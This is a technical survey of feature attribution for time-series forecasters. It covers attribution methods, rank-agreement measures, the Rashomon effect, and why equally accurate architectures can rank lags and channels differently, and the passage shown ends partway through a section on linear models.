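# Do Feature-Attribution Rankings Stay Stable Across Neural Architectures for Time Series?

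## Forecasting models, attribution methods and how rankings are compared

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model by giving each input a score, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to the model's output or accuracy. Sorting the inputs by score, usually by absolute size, produces an attribution ranking. For time series, such as hourly electricity use or a patient's heart rate, the ranking shows which variables or past moments mattered most. The ranking describes one trained model, though people tend to read it as a fact about the data. A model with a different architecture, or internal structure, may produce a different ranking from the same data.

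*Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (Choi, Park and Cho, 2026) reports almost no agreement between the channel rankings of two neural networks, iTransformer and TimeMixer. A channel is one variable of a multivariate series. In Electricity, a standard benchmark with 321 channels, each channel is one customer's consumption. Each network received 96 hours of history and predicted the next 192. Their mean squared errors on the Electricity test data were close, at 0.1643 for iTransformer and 0.1658 for TimeMixer. The researchers then measured how much each network's error on a target channel grew when they replaced the history of one other channel, using the same procedure, channels and test windows for both networks. Over 19 target channels from Electricity and two other datasets, the median rank correlation between the two networks was -0.009, where 1 means the same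 order and 0 means no relation. The networks' errors were this close only on Electricity; on the other two datasets, TimeMixer's error was about 9 and 16 percent higher than iTransformer's.

*ML-IAM v1.0* (2026) found more mixed results when it trained three models to imitate the large simulations of energy, economy and emissions that inform climate policy. All three fit well, explaining 97.1 to 98.5 percent of the variance in the test data. For carbon dioxide, coal and oil, the carbon price was the most important outside driver in every model. For gas, nuclear power, methane and nitrous oxide, the top driver was the carbon price, GDP or population, depending on the model. Some of that disagreement may come from the set-up, since one of the three was an ensemble of decision trees that also received its own earlier outputs as inputs and needed a different algorithm to compute its attribution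 scores. Still, someone with only one of these models could not tell which of its top drivers the others share.

### Forecasters and classifiers

A forecasting model takes a window of past values and predicts future ones. Its input is a table of *L* × *C* numbers, for *L* time steps and *C* channels, and its output covers the next *H* steps of one or more channels. The lag of an input step is its distance from the moment of the forecast. A time-series classifier takes the same kind of window but returns a label or a probability, such as the probability that an intensive-care patient is developing sepsis.

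Attribution methods treat classifiers and forecasters alike because they only need a single number to explain. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of one class. For a forecaster, the researcher has to choose a number, such as the value of one channel at one future hour or the error over the whole forecast. This choice can change the ranking. Within the same iTransformer, Choi and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.15 between the channel rankings for forecasts 96 and 336 steps ahead.

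Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, sorts current designs into recurrent, convolutional, linear and Transformer families. Seven names come up repeatedly in the work on attribution:

- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is recurrent. It reads the window one step at a time and carries a memory of fixed size forward, with gates that control what the memory keeps and what it drops.
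- A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides learned filters along the series. The filters look only backwards, and in deeper layers they skip more and more steps, so a few layers can cover a long past.
- DLinear splits the window into a moving-average trend and a remainder, applies one linear layer to each, and adds the results. It has no hidden layers.
- PatchTST is a Transformer, a network built on attention, in which each element of the input computes weights for how much to draw on every other element. It cuts the history of a channel into short patches and applies attention across the patches. It is a channel-independent model: it forecasts each channel from that channel's own past only.
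- iTransformer turns this around. It treats the whole history of a channel as one element and applies attention across channels.
- TimesNet finds the strongest periods in the series, such as a day or a week, folds the series into a grid with one axis for the period and one for the position within it, and runs two-dimensional convolutions over the grid, much as an image model would.
- TimeMixer averages the series down to several coarser time scales, separates trend from season at each, and mixes information between scales. Choi and colleagues ran it with its optional mixing of channels switched on.

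These designs limit what an attribution can show. In PatchTST, for example, a channel's forecast cannot depend on any other channel's history. But most of the designs leave largely open which inputs the trained network uses.

### Five ways to score an input

Here *f*(*x*) is the number to explain, *x<sub>c</sub>* is input *c*, and *b<sub>c</sub>* is that input's baseline, the value a method substitutes when it "removes" the input. The baseline is often the input's average in the training data.

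The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$g_c = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_c},$$

the rate at which the output changes when the input moves a little. One backward pass through the network delivers it for every input at once. It describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the present input, which is a weakness where the network's response has flattened out: an input can have pushed the forecast a long way and still have a gradient near zero.

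Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with that by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_c = (x_c - b_c)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_c}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), so they divide the whole difference between the actual output and the baseline output among the inputs.

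Ablation, or leave-one-out, does not use gradients. It sets one input to its baseline value, keeps the others unchanged, and takes the change in output as that input's attribution: *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *x<sub>c</sub>* set to *b<sub>c</sub>*).

Permutation importance works on a whole test set and looks at error instead of output. The analyst shuffles one input among the test examples, so that each example receives some other example's value, and records the rise in the average loss. In the notation of *Parameters Overshadowed by Price Lags* (2026), a study of Texas electricity prices,

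$$I_j = \mathcal{L}(f, \pi_j(\mathcal{D})) - \mathcal{L}(f, \mathcal{D}),$$

where *D* is the test set and π<sub>*j*</sub>(*D*) is the same set after the shuffling of input *j*. Time series call for some care here. Shuffling single time steps would turn a smooth curve into static that no model met in training. Choi and colleagues therefore replace a channel's entire history with the history of the same channel from another window, the donor. The replacement is realistic in itself but no longer belongs with the forecast at hand. They express the rise as a percentage of the original error and average it over 16 different assignments of donors. What comes out is functional reliance: how much a trained model's error grows when one input is disrupted. It is not a measure of cause and effect in the world that produced the data.

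Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the inputs are the players. Let *v*(*S*) be the payoff when only the inputs in the set *S* keep their real values and all others sit at baseline. With *P* for the set of all inputs, input *c* receives

$$\phi_c = \sum_{S \subseteq P\setminus\{c\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{c\}) - v(S)\big].$$

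The formula can be read as a procedure that starts with every input at baseline, restores them one by one in random order, and records how much the payoff changes when *c* is restored. The Shapley value of *c* is the average of that change over all possible orders, and the values of all inputs add up to *v*(*P*) − *v*(∅). SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the common name for a family of algorithms that estimate these values for machine-learning models.

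Shapley-based methods have to estimate their scores because the number of possible sets of players grows exponentially. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) treats each combination of a channel and a lag as a separate player. A weather dataset with 14 channels and 24 lags therefore has 336 players and 2<sup>336</sup> sets, so *TempShap* samples random orders of players, which adds some noise to the scores. The payoff can be the forecast itself or, as in most of *TempShap*, the forecast's negative squared error, in which case the scores measure how much each player contributes to accuracy.

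According to *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025), SHAP algorithms replace an absent feature with either a fixed baseline value or values drawn from other data. With a fixed baseline, the scores explain only deviations from that reference point. Drawing values is slow and can produce combinations that never occur, such as a midsummer temperature with a January load curve. Two papers that both report "SHAP values" may therefore differ in how absent features were handled.

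The methods hardly differ on a linear model. If *f*(*x*) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs with weights *w<sub>c</sub>*, then Integrated Gradients, ablation and Shapley values with the forecast as payoff all equal *w<sub>c</sub>*(*x<sub>c</sub>* − *b<sub>c</sub>*), where *b<sub>c</sub>* is the input's baseline value. The gradient is *w<sub>c</sub>* alone, so it can rank the inputs differently if some lie further from baseline than others. Zhao and colleagues used this closed form to test their estimator on three trained DLinear forecasters, and the estimates matched it.

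Attribution methods can disagree when inputs interact. Take *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 3, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and baselines of zero, so that the output is 3. The gradients are 1 and 3, so they rank the second input first. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give 1.5 to each input. Ablation gives 3 to each, because setting either input to its baseline makes the product zero, and its scores add up to twice the output.

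Ablation errs in the other direction when inputs are duplicated. Zhao and colleagues built a series in which two channels were equally noisy copies of one hidden signal. When the copies were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.98), ablating them one at a time attributed to the pair only 50 percent of the accuracy that the model lost when both were removed together, because the model could still use the other copy. Shapley values attributed 104 percent (± 8) to the pair.

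### Channels, lags and cells

An attribution ranking for a multivariate series can rank channels (such as customers or vital signs), lags, or single cells, each of which is one channel at one lag, such as respiration rate one step before the prediction. *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) ranks lags, scoring 100 past values of a share's volatility. Agreement at one level is weak evidence of agreement at the others. For example, temperature may rank first for two models even though one relies on this morning's reading and the other on yesterday's.

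Summing or averaging cell scores over time gives channel scores. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) ranks channels by averaging over all time points and all series, whereas *ML-IAM v1.0* sums scores over the input window. Zhao and colleagues point out that for Shapley values, adding up the values of a channel's cells does not give the value the channel would get as a single player. When the channel is a single player, all its cells enter and leave together, and *v* is evaluated on different sets. Channel rankings built from cell values and those computed directly are therefore different quantities, even for the same model and baseline.

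Rankings can also be local, explaining one forecast, or global, averaging over many. Permutation importance is global by construction. The other methods produce local scores, so to build a global ranking the analyst has to choose between averaging the signed scores and averaging their absolute values. A channel that raises the forecast by 3 units on half the days and lowers it by 3 on the other half has a signed average of zero and an absolute average of 3. It ranks last by the first measure and quite possibly first by the second. A comparison between architectures is therefore useful only if both rankings were produced by the same steps.

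### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Suppose model A ranks five channels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and model B ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4.

| Channel | Rank in A | Rank in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | -1 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| d | 4 | 5 | -1 |
| e | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of raw scores. Without ties it reduces to

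$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *d* is the difference in rank and *n* the number of inputs. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Kendall's tau compares how two rankings order each pair of channels. Five channels form ten pairs. The models order eight of them the same way and disagree on two, a against b and d against e, which gives τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Tau and rho both run from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, but they measure different things. A tau of 0.6 in one paper therefore does not mean worse agreement than a rho of 0.8 in another, since in this example the same two rankings give both values.

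Top-*k* overlap is the fraction of the first *k* inputs that two rankings share. The models put the same two channels on top, so the top-2 overlap is 1. But model A ranks channel a first and model B ranks channel b first, so the top-1 overlap is 0. Whether the models appear to agree fully or contradict each other therefore depends on whether a study reports two leading channels or only one. Some authors use the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared inputs by the number that appear on either list. For the top four channels, the overlap is 3/4 and the Jaccard index is 3/5.

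All of these measures need a comparison with chance, particularly when there are few inputs. Of the 120 ways to order five channels, eight reach a rho of 0.8 or more against a given ranking, so a random ranking would agree that closely about one time in fifteen. Top-*k* overlap can also be high whatever the rankings are. ETTh1, one of the datasets of Choi and colleagues, has only six other channels for each target, so any two top-five lists share at least four. Even a correlation that isn't due to chance can be less informative than it looks. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023), explanations of LSTMs reached tau values near 1 because the methods put nearly all the importance on the last few time steps.

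Noise pulls in the opposite direction. Permutation importance depends on which donors and which test windows the analyst happened to draw, and sampled Shapley values depend on the sampled orders. Two models could rely on exactly the same channels and still show imperfect agreement. To find out how much of this to expect, split the donors into two halves, compute a ranking of the same model from each half, and correlate the two. The result is the split-half reliability. If each measured score is a true score plus independent noise, and the reliability *r* is the share of the variance that comes from the true scores, then

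$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{measured A}, \text{measured B}) = \mathrm{corr}(\text{true A}, \text{true B}) \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

The true correlation cannot be larger than 1, so the expected measured correlation cannot exceed about √(*r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>). This limit is the noise ceiling.

On Electricity, Choi and colleagues report a split-half reliability over donors of 0.609 for iTransformer and 0.921 for TimeMixer, so the ceiling on the measured correlation between the two networks is about 0.75. Splitting the test windows instead of the donors gives reliabilities of 0.487 and 0.888 and lowers the ceiling to about 0.66. A measured correlation of 0.6 would therefore be close to the ceiling, and the missing 0.4 should not be read as disagreement. Noise of this size could not, however, explain a correlation near zero.

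The ceiling is approximate for three reasons. The formula holds for ordinary correlations but only roughly for rank correlations. Half the donors give a noisier ranking than all of them, so the ceiling for the full measurement is somewhat higher than these figures. Each of the two reliabilities covers one source of noise in measuring a trained network, but neither covers randomness in training.

### Three comparisons that look alike

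Papers that compare attribution rankings use three designs. Some apply different methods to the same model, for example to test whether Integrated Gradients and ablation rank an LSTM's inputs alike. Others apply the same method to different models, for example to test whether ablation gives the same ranking for an LSTM as for DLinear. A third group measures a method against some standard of correctness and tests whether it does equally well on every model. The second design tests stability across architectures directly, while the other two provide only indirect evidence.

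Mahmoud, Abdelmoreed and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning for early sepsis detection from ICU time-series data*, trained a TCN and a bidirectional LSTM (one that reads the window both forwards and backwards). Both reached an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 0.85. They used SHAP to rank cells for the TCN, and the key inputs included chloride nine steps before the prediction, respiration one step before and potassium three steps before. For the LSTM they used permutation importance to rank channels, and the list began with temperature, followed by mean arterial pressure and respiration. The two lists alone don't establish that the models disagree about what signals sepsis, because the difference could be due to the architecture, the method or the kind of entry ranked.

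The same problem occurs in a milder form in Hertel and colleagues' study of electricity load in southwest Germany. Their Transformer variant and a standard Transformer had typical errors of 265.9 and 263.1 megawatts, about 1 percent apart. Past load ranked first for the variant, but for the standard Transformer it ranked below the hour of the day and the day of the week and had much less weight. However, the rankings for the two networks were also computed with different SHAP algorithms. Two SHAP algorithms gave similar rankings on the standard Transformer, which makes the choice of algorithm a somewhat less likely cause of the difference, but both of those algorithms fill in absent inputs by sampling, and the one used for the variant does not.

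*Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (Ali, Sadykov and colleagues, 2026) has a cleaner design. It compares a small Transformer with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that works on summary statistics of the window. With three hours of data and an hour's warning time, the two had nearly equal median skill, 0.830 and 0.837 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each model type has a built-in importance measure, attention weights in the Transformer and a purity measure in the forest's trees. Because these measures are not comparable, Ali and colleagues use neither and instead apply the same permutation scheme to both models, permuting each channel's whole history as a unit. Although a random forest is not a neural network, the same requirement applies when comparing neural architectures. Importance scores must mean the same thing for both models before a difference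 between rankings can count as a difference between the models.

Whether the score means the same thing depends partly on the method's faithfulness, or how well its attributions reflect what the model computes, which can vary with the architecture. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) masked the inputs that each method ranked highest and measured how fast accuracy fell. On TCNs, plain and smoothed gradients produced the steepest fall on every dataset. On LSTMs, no method did clearly better than a random ranking. If gradient rankings of a TCN and an LSTM disagree, the networks may use different inputs, or the method may have worked on one and failed on the other. Agreement does not establish faithfulness either, since a method that always ranked the latest time step first would be perfectly stable across architectures and explain none of them.

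Even with one faithful method, a low correlation between architectures needs to be compared with the correlation between training runs of the same architecture. If two runs of one network agree no better than an LSTM and a Transformer do, the disagreement can't be attributed to architecture. *CAFO* (2024) ranked the channels of time-series classifiers across different models and over five repeated runs of one model, and found large variation within a single architecture under a single method.

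## Theory: why equally accurate models can rank inputs differently

Two models can forecast a series equally well while relying on different parts of its past. This happens when the data do not single out one way of combining the inputs. Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that McCullagh and Nelder warned in 1989 that data often support several models almost equally well.

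### From the Rashomon effect to the Rashomon set

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) called the existence of many different models with nearly equal error the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. He gave the example of a linear regression that may use only five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting models have an error within 1 percent of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations. Two share one variable, and the third shares none with either. An analyst's list of important variables would therefore depend on which of the three they fit.

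Breiman saw the same effect in neural networks. He trained a small network 100 times on three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He wrote that each "gave a different picture" but reported no attribution scores, so the experiment does not show whether the solutions ranked the inputs differently.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into a set that one can define exactly. The Rashomon set contains every model whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model:

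$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon \}.$$

Here *F* is the class of candidate models, *L* is the loss, *Z* is a random observation (inputs and target together), and *f*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model. The class may mix model forms, and Fisher and colleagues give the example of all linear models together with all small decision trees. It can therefore also include Transformers, linear forecasters and convolutional networks, and a comparison between architectures needs a mixed class like this.

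Other papers set the margin differently. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a percentage above the best observed loss, while *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) measures loss on a validation set and requires all models to share the same training data. The margin determines which models count as equally good. For example, the iTransformer and TimeMixer networks that Choi and colleagues trained on Electricity belong to the same Rashomon set if the margin is 1 percent of the better network's error, but not if it is half a percent. On the other two datasets, only a much wider margin would include both.

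*VAR* (2025) notes that researchers can now list the whole set for decision trees and for generalised additive models (sums of one curve per input), but can only sample it for neural networks. Two trained forecasters are two such samples, and they may be close together in a set that also contains very different models.

Researchers also have no agreed threshold for how much disagreement within the set is a problem. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, count any difference in how two near-optimal models rank their features as a Rashomon effect, even a swap between the two least important inputs. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a more lenient index. It finds the input that appears in the top *k* of the largest share of near-optimal models and measures how far that share falls short of 100 percent. This can be too lenient, because the index is zero whenever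 all the models share one top-*k* input, even if the other *k* − 1 places differ from model to model.

### Why lags and channels are collinear

Models in a Rashomon set can differ most in how they rank inputs when those inputs are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another. Time series inputs are often collinear because most measured quantities change little between readings. The correlation of a series with its own past values is called autocorrelation. In a first-order autoregressive process, the simplest mathematical model of it, each value equals the previous value times a constant φ, plus fresh noise, and values *k* steps apart have a correlation of φ<sup>*k*</sup>. With φ = 0.99, the correlation is 0.99 between neighbouring values and still 0.79 between values 24 steps apart. Sampling more often strengthens the correlation between neighbours. Daily and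 weekly cycles also create correlations between distant lags, such as the same hour yesterday and a week ago.

Channels are collinear when they share causes. For example, thousands of households turn up the heating on the same cold evening, so their electricity use rises together. Lags can also be nearly collinear, even when the readings are far apart in time. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.95 between different months' bills in a dataset of credit-card customers in Taiwan.

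### Two lags and two opposite rankings

Suppose a forecaster has only two inputs, the lags *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ = 0.99. The target is

$$y = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + e,$$

where *e* is independent noise with variance 1. The best possible model has weights (0.5, 0.5), and its expected squared error is 1, all of it noise. Model A has weights (0.9, 0.1) and model B has weights (0.1, 0.9). If a model's weights differ from the best ones by δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub>, its error exceeds the minimum by

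$$\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + 2\rho\,\delta_1\delta_2 .$$

For model A the differences are 0.4 and −0.4, so the excess is 0.16 + 0.16 − 0.3168 = 0.0032. Model B has the same excess. Both models' errors are therefore within about 0.3 percent of the best error, a difference too small to detect with most test sets.

Their rankings are nevertheless opposite. The gradient is 0.9 for one lag and 0.1 for the other, and on a linear model with standardised inputs the average sizes of Integrated Gradients, ablation and Shapley scores have the same ratio. Permutation importance separates the lags even more sharply:

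| Model | Weights | Expected error | Rise when lag 1 is shuffled | Rise when lag 2 is shuffled | Rise when both are shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.99 |
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.0032 | 1.61 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| B | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.0032 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 1.99 |

These scores are all correct, since model A depends mostly on lag 1 and model B on lag 2. The two models can be equally accurate because their forecasts differ by 0.8(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), and the difference between the lags has a variance of only 0.02. The lags are usually too close in value to tell from the data which one should have the larger weight.

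Models with nearly equal error can differ more in their rankings when the window is longer. Suppose the target is the average of 96 lags of an autoregressive series with φ = 0.99, again plus noise of variance 1. Adding 0.05 to the weight of every odd lag and subtracting 0.05 from the weight of every even lag raises the expected error by only about 0.002. The odd lags end up with weights of 0.06 and the even lags with −0.04, so all 48 odd lags outrank all 48 even ones by absolute size. Reversing the signs of the changes raises the error by the same amount but puts all the even lags on top, so the two models' top-48 lists have no lag in common.

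Opposite rankings at equal accuracy depend on noise in the outcome as well as collinearity. If the noise in the two-lag example had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, an excess of 0.0032 would be 32 percent of the best error, and models A and B would be clearly worse than the best model. Rudin attributes the Rashomon effect to noise in the outcome and says it may be much weaker where the inputs practically determine the answer, as in recognising a chair in a photograph. Equally accurate models are therefore more likely to rank inputs in opposite orders when a series is hard to forecast.

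### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. They start from a global attribution φ<sub>*j*</sub>(*f*), a score of zero or more for each input *j* in a trained model *f*, and define three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful to *f* if it places *j* above *k* whenever φ<sub>*j*</sub>(*f*) > φ<sub>*k*</sub>(*f*).
- It is stable if it is one fixed ranking, the same for every model in the class.
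- It is complete if it orders every pair of inputs and leaves no ties.

In this theorem, "faithful" means only that the ranking matches the given scores. The word has a broader meaning when researchers test whether an attribution method reflects what a model computes.

The theorem assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. The inputs fall into correlated groups, and for any two inputs *j* and *k* in the same group, the class of models contains one that scores *j* higher and another that scores *k* higher. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful to every model, stable and complete at once.

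The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some ranking is faithful, stable and complete, and take two inputs *j* and *k* from one group. Because the ranking is complete, it places one above the other, say *j* above *k*. Because it is stable, that order holds for every model. But the class contains a model that scores *k* above *j*, and a ranking faithful to that model must place *k* first. The same contradiction arises if the ranking places *k* first, because another model scores *j* higher. In the two-lag example, any ranking that puts one lag first is unfaithful to either A or B. A tie is also unfaithful, because each model scores one lag above the other. It would be acceptable only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, in which a ranking may leave a model's order open but not reverse it.

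Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies mathematical arguments line by line, so its correctness is not in doubt. But the proof establishes little beyond its assumption. They acknowledge in an appendix that the failure of one fixed ranking to match conflicting models is little more than a restatement of the Rashomon property. The property's definition also does not require the models to be accurate, so the conflict could come from a poor model.

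A second theorem fills that gap under two conditions. Swapping inputs *j* and *k* must leave the joint distribution of inputs and target unchanged, and exchanging them in any model in the class must produce a model that is also in the class. If a model scores *j* above *k*, the exchanged version scores *k* above *j* and has the same error, because the swap doesn't change the data distribution. If training is random and treats the two inputs alike, each order occurs half the time.

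Neighbouring lags rarely meet these conditions exactly. In an autoregressive series, lag 2 has a higher correlation with lag 3 than lag 1 does, so exchanging lags 1 and 2 changes the joint distribution. The second condition can also fail, because a recurrent network that reads the window in order may have no exact counterpart with two time steps exchanged. Two customers with similar habits come closer to meeting the conditions. The coin-flip prediction therefore doesn't apply directly to lags. However, the calculation for models A and B shows that weight changes with little effect on accuracy can reverse a ranking, and that reasoning still holds when the symmetry is only approximate.

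The first theorem applies to comparisons between architectures without requiring symmetry. If an LSTM scores channel *a* above channel *b* and an equally accurate Transformer does the reverse, no complete ranking of the two channels can be faithful to both. This follows directly from assuming that the two models disagree, and only measurements can show whether they do.

### The experiment with time-series features

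Caraker and colleagues also ran a small test on time series. They generated five autoregressive series, built 30 features from them using rolling windows, and trained 50 models with XGBoost. This library builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier trees. For each pair of features, they computed a flip rate, the share of model pairs that order the two features differently.

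Of the 30 pairs whose features came from the same series, eight (27 percent) had a flip rate above 10 percent. The highest flip rate was 0.508, close to the maximum possible, for a series' raw value and its own five-step rolling mean, which had a correlation of 0.996. However, the 10 percent threshold is low, since a pair exceeds it when just three of 50 models rank its features in the opposite order from the rest.

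One result fits the theory less well. Pairs of features from the same series had an average flip rate of 0.092, compared with 0.132 or 0.139 for pairs from different series, depending on whether the two series belonged to the same correlated group. If correlation were the main cause of flips, features from the same series should have changed places most often. A plausible explanation is that many features from different series were about equally important, so small differences between models could reorder them.

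All 50 models were tree ensembles of the same type. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can change the ranking of time-series features, but it doesn't compare neural architectures.

### Weak correlation, dominant inputs and groups

How much can correlation do when two inputs are not equally important? In a linear model, the cheapest way to close a gap of *g* between two true weights raises the expected squared error by *g*²(1 − ρ)/2. With noise of variance 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, or 1 percent of the best error, the largest gap that a near-optimal model can close is:

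| Correlation between the inputs | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 1.41 |

Weak correlation limits reversals to inputs of similar importance, but it does not rule them out. Even with no correlation, a near-optimal model could reverse true weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to avoid their theorem's conclusion, but their swapping argument does not rely on correlation, and two uncorrelated inputs of equal importance can also swap ranks. Stronger correlation lets a model close larger gaps in importance with little loss of accuracy.

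Their simulations with XGBoost show the same pattern. At a correlation of 0.5, the order of two inputs flipped about 50 percent of the time when their true effects were equal, 19 percent when the effects differed by 0.1, and never when they differed by 0.2 or more. At a correlation of 0.99, the order still flipped 48 percent of the time when the effects differed by 1.0. The exact thresholds are less certain, because at a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, one simulation gives a flip rate of 48 percent and another gives zero.

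A dominant input can keep its place despite strong correlation. Caraker and colleagues examined 32,581 loans from the lender Lending Club and found three correlated pairs of features, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.86, but none of the pairs was unstable. The borrower's age, for example, contributed about three times as much as the length of the credit history. They estimate the probability that a retrained model reverses a pair as

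$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{noise}}\right),$$

where the gap is the average difference between the two attributions across trained models, the noise is the standard deviation of that difference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap equals the noise, about 16 percent of models reverse the order. If it is twice the noise, about 2 percent do. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula was accurate when the gap was at least half the noise. Below that it predicted far too many reversals, 40 percent on average where 18 percent occurred.

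The stability of a ranking depends on the gap between attributions in the trained models, which can be small even when the true effects are far apart. If the target in the two-lag example depended on lag 1 alone, a model that split the weight evenly would perform only 0.005 worse. In a forecasting window, the most recent reading may matter so much that all models rank it first, while they disagree about the order of the other 95 lags. A top-1 comparison would then show perfect agreement, but a rank correlation over the whole window would show very little.

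Grouping correlated inputs removes much of the ambiguity. In the two-lag example, shuffling both lags together raises the error by 1.99 in the best model and in both A and B. Caraker and colleagues compared models on synthetic data with four groups of five features. At a correlation of 0.9 within groups, two features from the same group swapped order in 48 percent of comparisons between models, while two from different groups swapped in fewer than 2 percent.

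Those groups were constructed to be independent, but lags seldom form independent groups. When the correlation falls gradually from 0.99 between neighbouring lags to 0.79 between lags a day apart, there is no natural boundary between groups. Grouping adjacent lags also separates distant lags that can substitute for each other, such as the same hour on two different days. If one model relies on yesterday and another on last week, their rankings of daily blocks will still disagree. Two groups of similar total importance can also swap ranks, just as two single inputs can.

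### From possible to frequent disagreement

A large Rashomon set shows that rankings can differ, but not how often training produces models that differ. That depends on the amount of data and on how training chooses among the near-optimal models. For ordinary least squares on *n* independent examples, the estimated gap between the two lags' weights has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}},$$

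where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 1,000 examples this is 0.45, and about 7 percent of samples would give weights at least as lopsided as those of A or B. With 100,000 examples it is 0.045, and such models would practically never occur. The order of the two lags would still be random, since their true weights are equal, but the gap would be too small to matter. A ranking hides this because it records only the order.

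Poiret and colleagues compared SHAP scores across well-performing models on five public datasets, none of them time series. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training samples and converged as the number of samples grew. They tested linear models, tree ensembles and other standard classifiers, and left neural networks to later work.

Neural networks add another source of variation because training starts from random weights and usually stops before every direction in weight space has converged. In the two-lag example, each step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 removes about 40 percent of the remaining error in the sum of the two weights, but only 0.2 percent of the error in their difference. A model that starts at (0.4, −0.4) reaches about (0.83, 0.17) after 100 steps, and one that starts at (−0.4, 0.4) reaches (0.17, 0.83). Both are within 0.3 percent of the best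 error, but they rank the lags in opposite orders because they started from different weights. If the starting weights were close to zero, the final weights would be nearly equal.

The training procedure can also remove the variation. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the same data with different seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run). When they switched off random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models gave identical rankings. The set of near-optimal models had not changed, but training now always produced the same one.

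Their nearest evidence on neural networks comes from 20 small feedforward networks of one design, trained on a dataset with 30 tumour measurements as features. Of the 435 feature pairs, 87 percent had a flip rate above 10 percent, compared with 37 percent for XGBoost. Sampling noise in the SHAP scores explains only a small part of this, because recomputing the scores 20 times for a single network pushed just 11 percent of pairs over the threshold. The figures may still overstate the effect of training, since each seed generally also changed which examples went into the test set. With XGBoost, fixing the test set lowered the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. All 20 networks had the same architecture, so the result gives no estimate of how much instability a change of architecture would add.

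## What each architecture's equations imply for its attributions

Some effects of changing the architecture can be worked out from the models' equations without an experiment. The equations determine which inputs can affect a forecast, whether time steps enter one by one or in blocks, and what happens inside the model when an attribution method removes an input.

### Linear forecasters

DLinear has two linear layers and a moving average, but a single linear layer could produce the same forecasts. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, prove this by writing the moving average as a matrix *D*. The trend is then *Dx* and the remainder is *x* − *Dx*. If the layer for the remainder has weights *B*, the layer for the trend has weights *C*, and *c* is the sum of their biases, the forecast is

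$$\hat{y} = B(x - Dx) + C\,Dx + c = (B - BD + CD)\,x + c .$$

The expression in brackets is a single weight matrix. Each entry is the gradient of one forecast step with respect to one input step. These gradients are the same for every window, so DLinear's gradient ranking of lags for a given forecast step never changes.

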